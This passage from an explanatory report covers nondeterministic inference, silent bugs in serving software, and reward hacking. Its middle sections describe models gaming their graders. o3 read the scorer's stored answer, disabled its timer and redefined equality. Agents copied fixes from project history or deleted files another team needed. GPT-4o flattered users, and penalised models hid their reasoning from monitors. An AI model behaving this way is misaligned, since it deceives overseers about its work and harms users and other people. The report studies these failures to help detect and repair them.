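Investigators do not always find a clear cause for such an impression. In October 2025, OpenAI looked into similar complaints about Codex, its coding agent. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the Codex team found no single large fault, only gradual shifts in behaviour, some encouraged by new features, and several smaller problems. The investigation may have missed at least one problem. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, johnzfitch dates a fault in the command-line program to a release of 1 October 2025 and says he reported it, with a way to reproduce it, in January 2026.

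### Why identical requests get different answers

Investigations like these are harder because even a correct system can give different answers to the same request. This happens in practice even with the temperature at zero, when the answers should be identical because the sampler no longer draws at random. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, begins its explanation with the same rounding that complicates OpGuard's comparisons of training runs.

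Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits. Suppose a computer keeps three. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which it rounds back to 1,230, and adding another 4 again changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,230 plus 8 is 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. In general,

$$(a + b) + c \neq a + (b + c)$$

Thinking Machines Lab points out that the unpredictable finishing times of a GPU's parallel cores, which many engineers blamed, cannot be the main reason that the order of addition varies. When a GPU repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data, the results are identical to the last bit, and the calculations that a language model needs to produce a token generally avoid operations whose result depends on timing.

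The order in which a server adds numbers can change with the number of requests, because it processes several users' requests together as a batch. With a large batch, each core can compute whole sums by itself. With a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the software may split one sum among several cores and combine the partial results at the end. The new order can change how the total is rounded, so one person's answer can depend on how many others are using the server at that moment, even though the model doesn't use their text to produce it.

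To measure the effect, the lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times, with the temperature at zero and 1,000 tokens per answer. It received 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 began giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the answers then diverge because each token depends on the ones before it.

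The lab then replaced three kinds of operation with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The repeatable version was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, it took 55 seconds to handle 1,000 requests, or 42 after some optimisation, compared with 26 for the standard software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a repeatable mode that the developers of SGLang, an open-source serving framework, built on this work.

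Rounding differences also matter in reinforcement learning, where one program often generates the model's outputs and another updates its parameters. If the two programs round differently, they assign slightly different probabilities to the same text, and the model learns from outputs that do not quite match its current behaviour. In an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, the reward collapsed partway through such a run. Training went smoothly when the lab either corrected statistically for the mismatch or made the two programs agree bit for bit.

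This variation is not in itself a bug, and the 80 answers about Feynman may all be equally good. But engineers who get used to small discrepancies may dismiss one that comes from a real fault. Anthropic's sampler bug also appeared and disappeared as the batch size changed, so for a while it could have been mistaken for ordinary variation.

### What bug reports reveal

Much of the software that runs models is open source, and researchers have studied its public bug reports. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 705 failures that people reported after trying to run or fine-tune DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models themselves. Many were obvious because the program crashed, which happened in 61 percent of cases. In 34 percent, it produced wrong or useless results. Incompatible libraries, insufficient memory and other problems in the surrounding system caused about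 46 percent of the failures, users' own settings caused 25 percent, and defects in the software itself caused 14 percent. Half of those defects were in the tokenizer and related text processing, often in the handling of the special markers that structure a conversation. These text-processing defects led to wrong output four times as often as to a crash.

Liu and colleagues classified 929 bugs in five inference engines and found that more than 35 percent did not cause a crash. Both studies probably undercount silent failures, because users are less likely to report them. Liu and colleagues also list signs of failure that a tester can spot without knowing the right answer, such as garbled characters, repeated passages, abnormal length and incoherent text. Anthropic's new check for unexpected characters is a test of this sort.

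*The Foundation Cracks* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied 313 bug fixes from 2024 in two popular libraries, Hugging Face's Transformers and the serving framework vLLM. The most common cause was incorrect use of a programming interface, such as calling the right function with the wrong parameter, which accounted for 32 percent of the bugs in Transformers and 48 percent in vLLM. Errors in implementing an algorithm came second, at around 30 percent in each.

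Only 14 of the 230 bugs in Transformers made an existing test fail when they first entered the code. That figure understates how many bugs the tests catch, because a bug that a test catches before the code is merged needs no later fix and so is not in the sample. Of 139 missed bugs examined more closely, 32 percent were in functions that no test ran. Another 42 percent were in functions that the tests ran, but without the conditions that trigger the bug. For example, one model had an option to reuse cached results, but the tests ran the model only with that option off. In the remaining 26 percent, the tests ran the faulty code but did not check for the error it produced.

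The last group reflects the difficulty of deciding whether a test result is correct, since nobody can write down in advance the right value of every number inside a language model. About 40 percent of the tests in the two libraries compare results with expected outputs that developers specified by hand. In differential testing, developers instead run the same calculation in two ways that should agree, such as on two kinds of chip, through two functions of the same library, or in two different libraries. About 21 percent of vLLM's tests work like this, often with Transformers as the reference. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues warn that vLLM may then inherit any mistake in Transformers.

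### Comparing a faulty framework with a trusted one

Differential testing can also locate a fault that people already suspect. When Google's Gemma 3 model ran on vLLM, its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, was almost 30 percent lower than with Transformers. When asked for the cost of a food order with a delivery fee and a tip, the model gave the correct 29 dollars under Transformers and 100 dollars under vLLM. In Gemma 3, five of every six layers should use only a limited window of recent text, and the sixth should use all of the text. vLLM had applied the window to every layer, and its developers took three months to discover the error.

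*Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that automates the search. The paper's review of 70 resolved silent errors in vLLM and SGLang found that developers compared the faulty framework with another one in about half the cases, mostly by hand. About 31 percent of the errors came from the framework's general machinery, 26 percent from the code for a particular model, and 25 percent from kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on a chip. The remaining 19 percent or so came from numerical precision alone, with no mistake in the logic.

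Ekka cannot compare two runs bit for bit, as OpGuard, the training tool described earlier, does, because two frameworks may organise the same model differently and add numbers in different orders. So an AI agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the main tests, first works out which components correspond. vLLM may do in one component what Transformers does in three, and components with the same name may do different things, so the agent has to read the code. It then writes short programs that rearrange the recorded outputs of each matching pair into the same shape.

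The last step separates bugs from rounding. Ekka runs the reference framework twice, once at the usual low precision and once at full precision, to see how much error rounding causes on its own. For each component it computes

$$R = \frac{\lVert X_T - Y_R \rVert}{\lVert X_R - Y_R \rVert + \epsilon}$$

where X_T is the output of the suspect framework, X_R is the reference's output at low precision and Y_R is the reference's output at full precision. The small number ε prevents division by zero. If rounding moves the reference by 0.02 and the suspect framework is off by 0.021, the ratio is about 1, which is what a correct component should give. If the suspect is off by 0.1, the ratio is about 5. Ekka treats values above 1.5 as suspicious and looks for the earliest component after which the ratio stays high, since an error carries over into everything computed later. In the researchers' measurements,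 99 percent of the correct components stayed below 1.41, and the faulty ones ranged from 3.13 to more than 1,000.

Gu and colleagues tested Ekka on 17 real bugs from vLLM and SGLang. In each run, Ekka names three suspect components, and the run succeeds if the faulty one is among them. Ekka succeeded on 80 percent of first attempts and found 15 of the 17 bugs (88 percent) within five attempts. The researchers report that its first-attempt accuracy was 28 percent better than that of one general-purpose coding agent and 34 percent better than that of another. A diagnosis cost just under 30 dollars on average. On nine of the bugs, first-attempt success fell from 84 to 39 percent when the researchers removed the tools and worked examples that help Ekka line up the outputs.

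Over a month, Ekka also diagnosed four unresolved bugs, and the developers confirmed all four. One made an image model draw garbled lettering. Another, in an attention kernel, is also among the 17 test cases.

The 80 percent figure applies to bugs that suit the method. Gu and colleagues chose errors in the model code and kernels that they could reproduce on their own machines, and left out some that depended on special hardware or on several requests running at once. They attribute only about half of all silent errors to that part of the software. Ekka needs a trustworthy reference and a difference that appears every time, so it would have been little use against Anthropic's misrouting or an intermittent sampler bug. Someone must also notice that the answers are worse and find a prompt that shows it before Ekka can be used. Anthropic received its first complaints in early August 2025 and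 opened an investigation only near the end of the month.

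## When the score misses what was wanted

Training can produce unwanted behaviour even when the code has no errors, because it maximises a score, and the score can leave out part of what the developers wanted. The problem is older than AI. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and so improve their ratings. The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. It holds that once people optimise a measure, the measure tends to stop tracking what they cared about.

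Reward hacking and specification gaming are the usual terms in AI for getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. In a well-known early case, a program meant to win a boat race drove in circles instead, because it earned points by collecting bonus items.

### A higher score and a worse result

Let π stand for a policy, the rule by which a system chooses its actions. Let U(π) be the policy's true utility, meaning how good its behaviour is by the designers' own standards, and let R(π) be the proxy reward it earns on average. Training uses only R, because nobody can write a program that computes U. Skalse and colleagues call the pair hackable if the system could follow two policies, π and π′, for which

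$$R(\pi) < R(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad U(\pi) > U(\pi')$$

Moving from π to π′ then raises the score and makes the result worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values these rooms at 1, 1.5 and 3, but the designers ignore the differences and give the robot one point per room. Suppose that the kitchen takes as long as the other two rooms together, and that the robot has time for only one of these jobs. Training might then go like this:

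| Stage of training | Rooms cleaned | Proxy reward R | True utility U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 0 | 0 |
| Early | Kitchen | 1 | 3 |
| Late | Attic and bedroom | 2 | 2.5 |

Early on, R and U rise together, so the designers have reason to trust the reward. Further training doubles R but lowers U. The same reward would be safe if the owner valued the kitchen at 2 instead of 3, because the two smaller rooms would then be worth more than the kitchen. So whether a proxy is hackable can depend on exact values that designers rarely know.

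Skalse and colleagues also prove that almost no completely safe proxies exist when a system may act at random. The argument is short if the system can flip a weighted coin at the start and then follow one of two policies. Assume that R and U never disagree about which of two policies is better, and that neither is constant. Let the system follow the best policy with probability p and the worst policy otherwise. As p goes from 0 to 1, both R and U rise steadily from their lowest value to their highest. Any other policy therefore has the same U as this mixture at some value of p, and the same R at some possibly different value. Suppose p is 0.4 for U and 0.6 for R. The mixture with p = 0.5 then has a higher U and a lower R than the policy, which contradicts the assumption. The two values of p must always be equal, so R ranks all policies exactly as U does. If the system can follow only a finite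 number of policies, other safe proxies always exist.

The definition is strict, as its authors admit. It counts a pair of policies even if training would never find them, and a hackable reward may never be hacked in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, proposes a looser test that starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximises it, π*, does worse than the base:

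$$U(\pi^*) < U(\pi_{\text{base}})$$

This comes closer to what developers want to know, which is whether training on this reward will leave them worse off than before. But they would still need to measure U. For a chatbot, they often learn about U from complaints.

### Goblins in GPT-5

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and the company checked its answers for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for those words to be included. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and the use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The words appeared in metaphors, where a single use was harmless, and the company was not especially alarmed.

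The creatures became more common still with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where they occurred. At the time, ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, and the system prompt for one of them, "Nerdy", asked for a playful and enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of goblins, so the word was nearly 80 times as common per response with Nerdy as without it. If the habit had come from an internet fashion, it should have been spread more evenly.

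The prompt could explain some of this, but not why the habit grew from one model to the next. OpenAI suspected the rewards, so its staff used Codex to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2 percent of the audited datasets, it gave higher scores to the outputs containing either word. The designers had wanted a playful style, but the reward they used as a proxy for it happened to favour one kind of metaphor.

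OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the words also spread to answers without it. The company found that during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt, though they started from a much lower level without it. Both conditions train the same parameters, and nothing in reinforcement learning confines a habit to the prompt under which it was rewarded.

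The habit then returned through the training data, because some of a model's outputs become examples for the next model's fine-tuning. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

In March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and mentions of creatures fell. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy setting, yet it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had. Employees noticed as soon as they tried it in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction to the harness telling the model to avoid the words.

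The audit is good evidence of where the habit began, but the evidence that it spread is weaker. Two rates that rise together could have a common cause, and OpenAI says only that the data suggest a transfer. The investigators were also lucky that "goblin" is a rare word and easy to count. If a reward had slightly favoured overconfident answers, that habit could have spread in the same way, and no word search would have found it.

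### The update that flattered users

After an update in April 2025, GPT-4o flattered users. By OpenAI's account, it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which helped to weaken the main reward that had kept flattery in check.

An example with invented numbers shows how changing the weights on two rewards can favor flattery over honesty. Someone asks for an opinion on a poor business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on predicted user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main reward has a weight of 0.9 and the ratings 0.1, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.77 to 0.63. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, even though neither reward has changed and each is still reasonable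 on its own.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts to measure mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results generally looked good, and the small number of users who received the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Safety tests concentrated on harm that malicious users might cause and on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. None of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although researchers at the company had discussed the risk for some time. The expert testers who found the model slightly off had not been told to look for flattery, and some worried more about its tone and style.

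The good result of the A/B test was weak evidence, because the test relied on thumbs ratings, users' preferences between answers and patterns of use. Training had just rewarded the model for earning thumbs up. Whatever behavior a reward produces, including mistakes, will tend to score well on a test that uses the same signal. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user may rate an answer highly today and regret following it next month.

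OpenAI afterwards added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems even when the evidence is only qualitative and the metrics look good. Its explanation of the cause gives no figures for how much each change contributed to the sycophancy.

### Measured rates

Flattery and goblins came from rewards that a learned model computes or users supply. Much of the recent evidence of reward hacking comes from tasks such as coding, even though a program can check the answers there. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own, found many cases when it tested o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in June 2025, describes a task in which o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program searched the scoring system's memory for the correct answer, which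 the scorer had already computed, and returned that instead of doing the calculation. It also disabled the function the scorer needed to measure time, so it appeared to be almost infinitely fast. In another case, o3 redefined what "equal" meant so that any comparison with the right answer succeeded.

METR found reward hacking in 0.7 percent of o3's runs on HCAST, a broad collection of mostly software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems, and on one of those problems it eventually occurred in every run. METR suggests this is because o3 could read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench, which made the program easier to bypass and may also have given the model the idea. RE-Bench is also harder and used a different harness, so the comparison does not show which difference caused the gap.

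Both figures are probably too low. METR looked for hacks either by inspecting suspiciously high scores or by having another model read the transcripts. When it tried both methods on the same runs of an older model, it found two hacks with both methods, two only through the transcripts, and one only through the scores.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) investigates what drives this behaviour, using eight settings, five of which involve no coding. In one, a customer service assistant must send every customer a rating link, and the researchers measure how much more often it leaves out the link after a conversation with an angry customer. In another, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In a third, the model must summarise several articles, one of which is an empty file, and a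 loose automatic check will accept an invented summary. Every leading model tested exploited the scoring in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and the two Claude models least.

Researchers compared four pairs of open models to measure the effect of training. In each pair, the second model was the first after further training that included reinforcement learning for reasoning. In all four pairs the later model gamed its instructions more often, by between 32 and 170 percent in relative terms. (An increase of 170 percent would take a rate of 10 percent to 27 percent.) The average increase was 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others, which fits the training's heavy use of mathematics and code. Letting a model reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models tested for this gamed their instructions more often with high effort than with low, but for three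 of them the difference was within the margin of error.

The researchers point out that part of the increase in the training result may reflect greater ability rather than a greater tendency to exploit, since some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder settings to exploit anything. They also had no access to the leading models' training environments, so they cannot tell whether those models had learned particular exploits during training or whether reasoning training encourages such exploits more generally.

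*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, cites another comparison within one model family, with exploit rates of 0.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9 percent for R1-Zero, a version trained further with reinforcement learning. The second rate is about 23 times the first, a far larger increase than any that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found. The survey warns against pooling such rates and recommends that researchers report how many runs they made, whether the model could inspect the tests, how they decided what counted as an exploit, and whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole.

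### Do more capable models do it more?

Rogero (2026) reviewed the evidence in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He separates how sophisticated the hacks are from how often they occur. He sees a clear rise in sophistication, from simulated creatures that exploited errors in their physics software, to models that extract a task's hidden tests, to the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. These cases come from different developers and tasks, and striking ones are more likely to be published, so they are better evidence of what the newest models can do than of how typical such behaviour is.

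Rogero calls the results on how often models hack mixed. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, found that more capable models generally hacked more, except among GPT models. *ImpossibleBench*, whose tasks can be passed only by violating the instructions, found the same general pattern, except among Claude models. *SpecBench*, which compares results on visible and hidden tests, found that more capable models hacked less. METR reported in June 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

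*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026), a study from the data company Scale AI, examined 3,810 runs in which an agent had passed a task to determine whether the agent had earned the pass. Its clearest data come from SWE-Bench Pro, in which an agent repairs real software and must pass hidden tests. Some tasks accidentally included the later official repair in the project's stored history, where an agent could copy it. The researchers compared models from the same company on tasks that all of those models had passed. The share of these tasks with a confirmed violation rose from 24 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73 percent for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11 percent for Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from 2 percent for GPT-5.1 to 68 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, then fell to zero for GPT-6 Astra.

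These percentages count only the tasks a model passes, so if a model stops copying the answer and fails a task, that task drops out of the count. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of those. But on the 36 tasks that both models passed, Fable 5 had a violation rate of 67 percent, so most of the fall is real. The cause is less certain, because the runs differed in whether agents could reach the stored history or the internet, and Luo and colleagues decline to attribute the fall to better training.

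Later tests also found low cheating rates for some of the newest models and very high ones for others. In October 2026 the Center for AI Safety published CheatBench, which measures how often models take illegitimate shortcuts. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives rates of 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 39 percent for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 75 percent for Gemini and DeepSeek, and 78 percent for Grok. In December the security company Gray Swan released a test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments. One scenario asks an agent to free space in a shared store, where it can meet the target by deleting files that another team needs. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports rates on this test of 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. UA.News's *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations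 less often* gives 4.1 percent for Opus 5.5, below its 11 percent on CheatBench.

Models from the same period vary widely in how often they cheat, so a simple relationship between capability and cheating is unlikely. A more capable model can find exploits that a weaker one would miss, but it can also solve more tasks honestly. Developers' training choices also affect the rate. Task difficulty seems to have a more consistent effect. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine coding models problems in an environment from which he had removed the answers. Nearly all of them still searched for a solution to copy, mostly on the hardest problems. A low cheating rate on tasks that a model finds easy may therefore be a poor guide to its rate on harder ones.

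### Exploiting a gap or misreading the request

Unlike a program in a boat race, which has no concept of a race or of cheating, a language model can often describe what its user wanted. After o3 had proposed the plan for the graphics chip, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Because o3 gave these answers afterwards, they do not prove that the same judgement played a part in the plan. METR therefore had OpenAI run a classifier over o3's private reasoning from 2,752 queries. In the flagged cases that METR read, o3 had reasoned about the hack in much the same terms as in its visible output.

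METR also varied the instructions on one task and ran o3 20 times with each version. If the model had merely misunderstood what was allowed, a plain prohibition should have helped. Rogero reproduces the rates:

| Addition to the instructions | Runs with a plan to hack |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
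| The result will serve Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

A single run changes the result by five percentage points, so most of the variation could be chance. But the results rule out a large effect of the warnings on this task.

Other cases are less clear. On some tasks, o3 reliably answered that its exploit was what the user had intended. One task allowed only a few specified operations, and models often got high scores by using forbidden ones. METR left this task out of its counts because the models might have forgotten the rule. In another task, o3 tried to read an answer file that did not exist. METR counted those attempts because training might have taught o3 to look for such files, but conceded that it is unclear whether trying to read a nonexistent file is cheating.

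To draw this distinction, Luo and colleagues count a violation only if the record shows a concrete way around the task, a deliberate choice to use it, and a connection with the grade. One agent met all three conditions when it fetched the official version of the test file it was supposed to write, asked for the text "verbatim", and reproduced its details. Another agent wrote seven working tests but put them in a new file, although the grading rules required an existing one. It passed anyway, but nothing suggested that it meant to deceive, so the researchers treated the case as a weakness of the grader.

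Such judgements remain difficult. Two of the researchers independently labelled 39 runs as earned or unearned and agreed on 87 percent. But most runs fell into one category, which makes agreement by chance likely. A measure that corrects for chance gave only 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement. One researcher was consistently harsher than the other.

The difference affects which fix to choose. Clearer instructions help a model that has misread the request or has no honest way to finish. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models to skip any task they could not do, the rate of invented summaries for the empty file fell below 3 percent for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7 percent.

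### Repairs and what they select for

Changing the instructions is the easiest repair. In the same study, telling models not to use the specific exploit in each setting lowered the rate for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. This almost eliminated invalid sales but had less effect on the coding tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), which plants a known loophole in command-line tasks, found that four of five leading models used the loophole less as the instructions disclosed more about it. Both results depend on knowing the loophole in advance. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that developers usually do not, so the benefit in practice is likely to be smaller.

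Improving the grader addresses the cause more directly, but a larger reward model is not necessarily a better one. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs that each contained a good answer and one built to exploit the grader. The models' average rates of preferring the good answer ranged from 67.5 to 84.1 percent, where guessing would give 50. Every model was weak in at least one category. When the bad answer was a version with its expressions of doubt removed, one model preferred the good answer only 21 percent of the time. The largest model, with 20 billion parameters, did worse in most categories than several much smaller ones.

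Developers can also patch the environment to block an exploit. Luo and colleagues did this for three tasks and found that blocking the recorded exploit was not enough. In one task, they removed the answer from the project's history, and a replay of the old exploit failed. But a readable copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere on the system, and one of seven new attempts read it. After the researchers deleted the copy, they ran another trial with two models, in which no attempt reached the protected material and one passed legitimately. In another task, agents had downloaded a finished description of the robot they were meant to reconstruct. Only one attempt in nine succeeded after the researchers cut off internet access, so the old pass rate had mostly measured the ability to find the file.

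Another repair is to have a monitor look for hacks during training and give them a negative reward. METR raised the most serious objection, which is that training could replace blatant hacks with subtle ones instead of honest work. Suppose the monitor catches 90 percent of blatant hacks and 10 percent of subtle ones, and that a hack gets a reward of −1 if caught and 1 if not. A blatant hack is then worth −0.8 on average and a subtle one 0.8. An honest attempt at a hard problem that succeeds 30 percent of the time, and gets 1 for success and nothing for failure, is worth only 0.3, so training would favour the subtle hack. These numbers are invented, but METR and Rogero both cite an experiment at OpenAI in which penalising a model for suspicious reasoning led it to hide the reasoning and keep hacking.

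For this reason METR prefers to use the monitor only to find exploits, and then to correct the scoring program. Once a patch works, the exploit earns nothing even when unmonitored, so training is less likely to favour concealment. The objection still partly applies, because the exploits that survive patching are the ones developers overlooked. Rogero reports that when the team behind the Qwen models blocked certain commands for reaching GitHub, agents tried others. He also describes inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that exploiting the reward is acceptable. This is meant to limit how far learning to hack generalises into the broader misbehaviour that can follow, but it leaves the faulty reward in place.

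This dispute makes the low rates of late 2026 hard to interpret. Developers may have removed the exploits from their training environments, or they may have trained their models to avoid the kinds of hack that monitors recognise. Luo and colleagues require direct evidence of intent in the record, so their method would miss a model that left none. Mantas Mazeika, one of the researchers behind CheatBench, told IT Brew that training may inadvertently teach models to evade their monitors, a problem he described as mainly theoretical until recently. In 2025, METR advised evaluators to search more carefully if blatant reward hacking ever disappeared.

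## What training leaves undetermined

Even if the training code has no errors and the score measures exactly what the designers want, a model can go wrong on new inputs, because the score covers only the cases that come up in training and testing. Many different models can do equally well on those cases, and which one training produces may depend on something nobody thought important, such as the random numbers that set the model's initial parameters.

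D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, illustrate the problem with a standard model of an epidemic. It has two unknowns: β, the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease, and D, the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, the number of infected people I grows as

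$$\frac{dI}{dt} \approx \left(\beta - \frac{1}{D}\right) I$$

Early data therefore determine only the difference β − 1/D. If that difference is 0.2, the data fit both β = 0.7 with D = 2 and β = 0.25 with D = 20. The two pairs give the same curve for the first weeks, but infections later peak at about 4.5 percent of the population with the first pair and about 48 percent with the second. A program that fits the early data perfectly may return either pair, depending on the starting values of its search.

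### Equally good on the test

The general definition needs a measure of how well a model f does on average. Let P be the source of the training examples, each with an input X and a correct answer Y, and let ℓ be the loss on one example. The expected loss is

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\,\ell(f(X), Y)\,]$$

Developers estimate it with a held-out test, a set of examples from the same source that they kept out of training. For a small tolerance ε, the models that do about as well as possible form the set

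$$\mathcal{F}^* = \{\, f : R_P(f) \le \min_g R_P(g) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different members of this set. This is harmless as long as the members all behave alike wherever people use them, but it becomes a problem when inputs after release come from a different source, Q, on which their losses differ widely. The held-out test estimates only the loss on P, so it provides no basis for choosing one member over another.

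D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with a more familiar failure, in which a misleading clue improves the test score. Doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions that they thought cancerous, and a network trained on the photographs came to rely on the ink. Any model that does well on such photographs will tend to use the marks, so retraining reproduces the fault, and removing it lowers test accuracy. When the problem is underspecification, a sound model would score just as well as a faulty one. Two training runs may produce models with different faults, and a developer who knows what behavior to ask for can often get it without losing any accuracy.

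Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, try to measure the degree of underspecification. They take all the models that a given network could become and find the largest group whose members fit the data well but give different answers on unfamiliar inputs. The degree of underspecification is that group's share of all the models. Taken literally, this definition is too strict, because it requires any two members to disagree on almost all of those inputs. When only two answers are possible, at least two of any three models must agree on each input, so no group of three or more could meet the requirement.

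Their practical method, which is more useful, trains several models together and penalises them for being sensitive to the same input features. Given photographs of birds in the countryside and cars in cities, one model might then rely on the object's shape and another on the background. If both models fit the data, the data does not determine which feature matters. Someone still has to choose between the models, using knowledge or test cases from outside the original data.

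### Fifty networks with the same accuracy

D'Amour and colleagues tested how much an arbitrary choice can matter by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the initial parameters and other random steps. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier already trained on 300 million images. They then ran all the copies through stress tests, which check behaviour that the ordinary test does not cover. Some used ImageNet photographs with heavy artificial damage, and one, ObjectNet, used photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets, both in percent.

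| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet test | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated images | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

On pixelated images, the ResNet copies' scores varied more than 20 times as much as on the ordinary test. A copy's ordinary score barely predicted its score on damaged images, and doing well on one kind of damage did not predict doing well on another. Copies with equal accuracy also disagreed about individual images. On average, two ResNet copies gave different labels to 16 percent of the ordinary test images and 51 percent of the ObjectNet images.

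The table also shows a limit to what underspecification can explain. Pixelation lowered the ResNet copies' accuracy by 56 percentage points on average, and the result varied by only a few points with the seed. Most of the loss was common to all 50 copies, so even the best one would have been a poor classifier of pixelated images.

The same method gave results of varying strength in other fields. For a system that detects diabetic eye disease, the researchers trained ten copies, using different random seeds in the last stage of training. The copies varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). For a classifier of skin conditions, they looked for unusual variation between copies within each of four skin-type groups. Only one group gave a low p-value (0.03), and with four groups, at least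 one result that low would occur by chance about one time in nine. The researchers call this analysis exploratory.

In a language experiment, the researchers trained the BERT model five times from scratch and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The resulting models matched human judgements about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then measured, for a range of professions, whether each model treated a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" as closer to a sentence about a man or about a woman. The correlation between these associations and the real share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models. Two companies could therefore have followed the same recipe, got about the same test result, and released models that differed widely in how strongly they stereotyped by gender.

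### Correcting a cancer model with doctors' knowledge

When many models can achieve similar test scores, developers can choose among them. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) did so in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, using records of 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer. Their models predicted from 23 features whether a patient would still be alive ten years after treatment. One model, trained on 68,345 of the records, predicted that survival sometimes improves as the tumour stage gets worse, with everything else fixed. Its predictions also rose and fell oddly with two other measures of the disease. Doctors who saw these patterns would have reason to distrust the model, although it performed well on the test.

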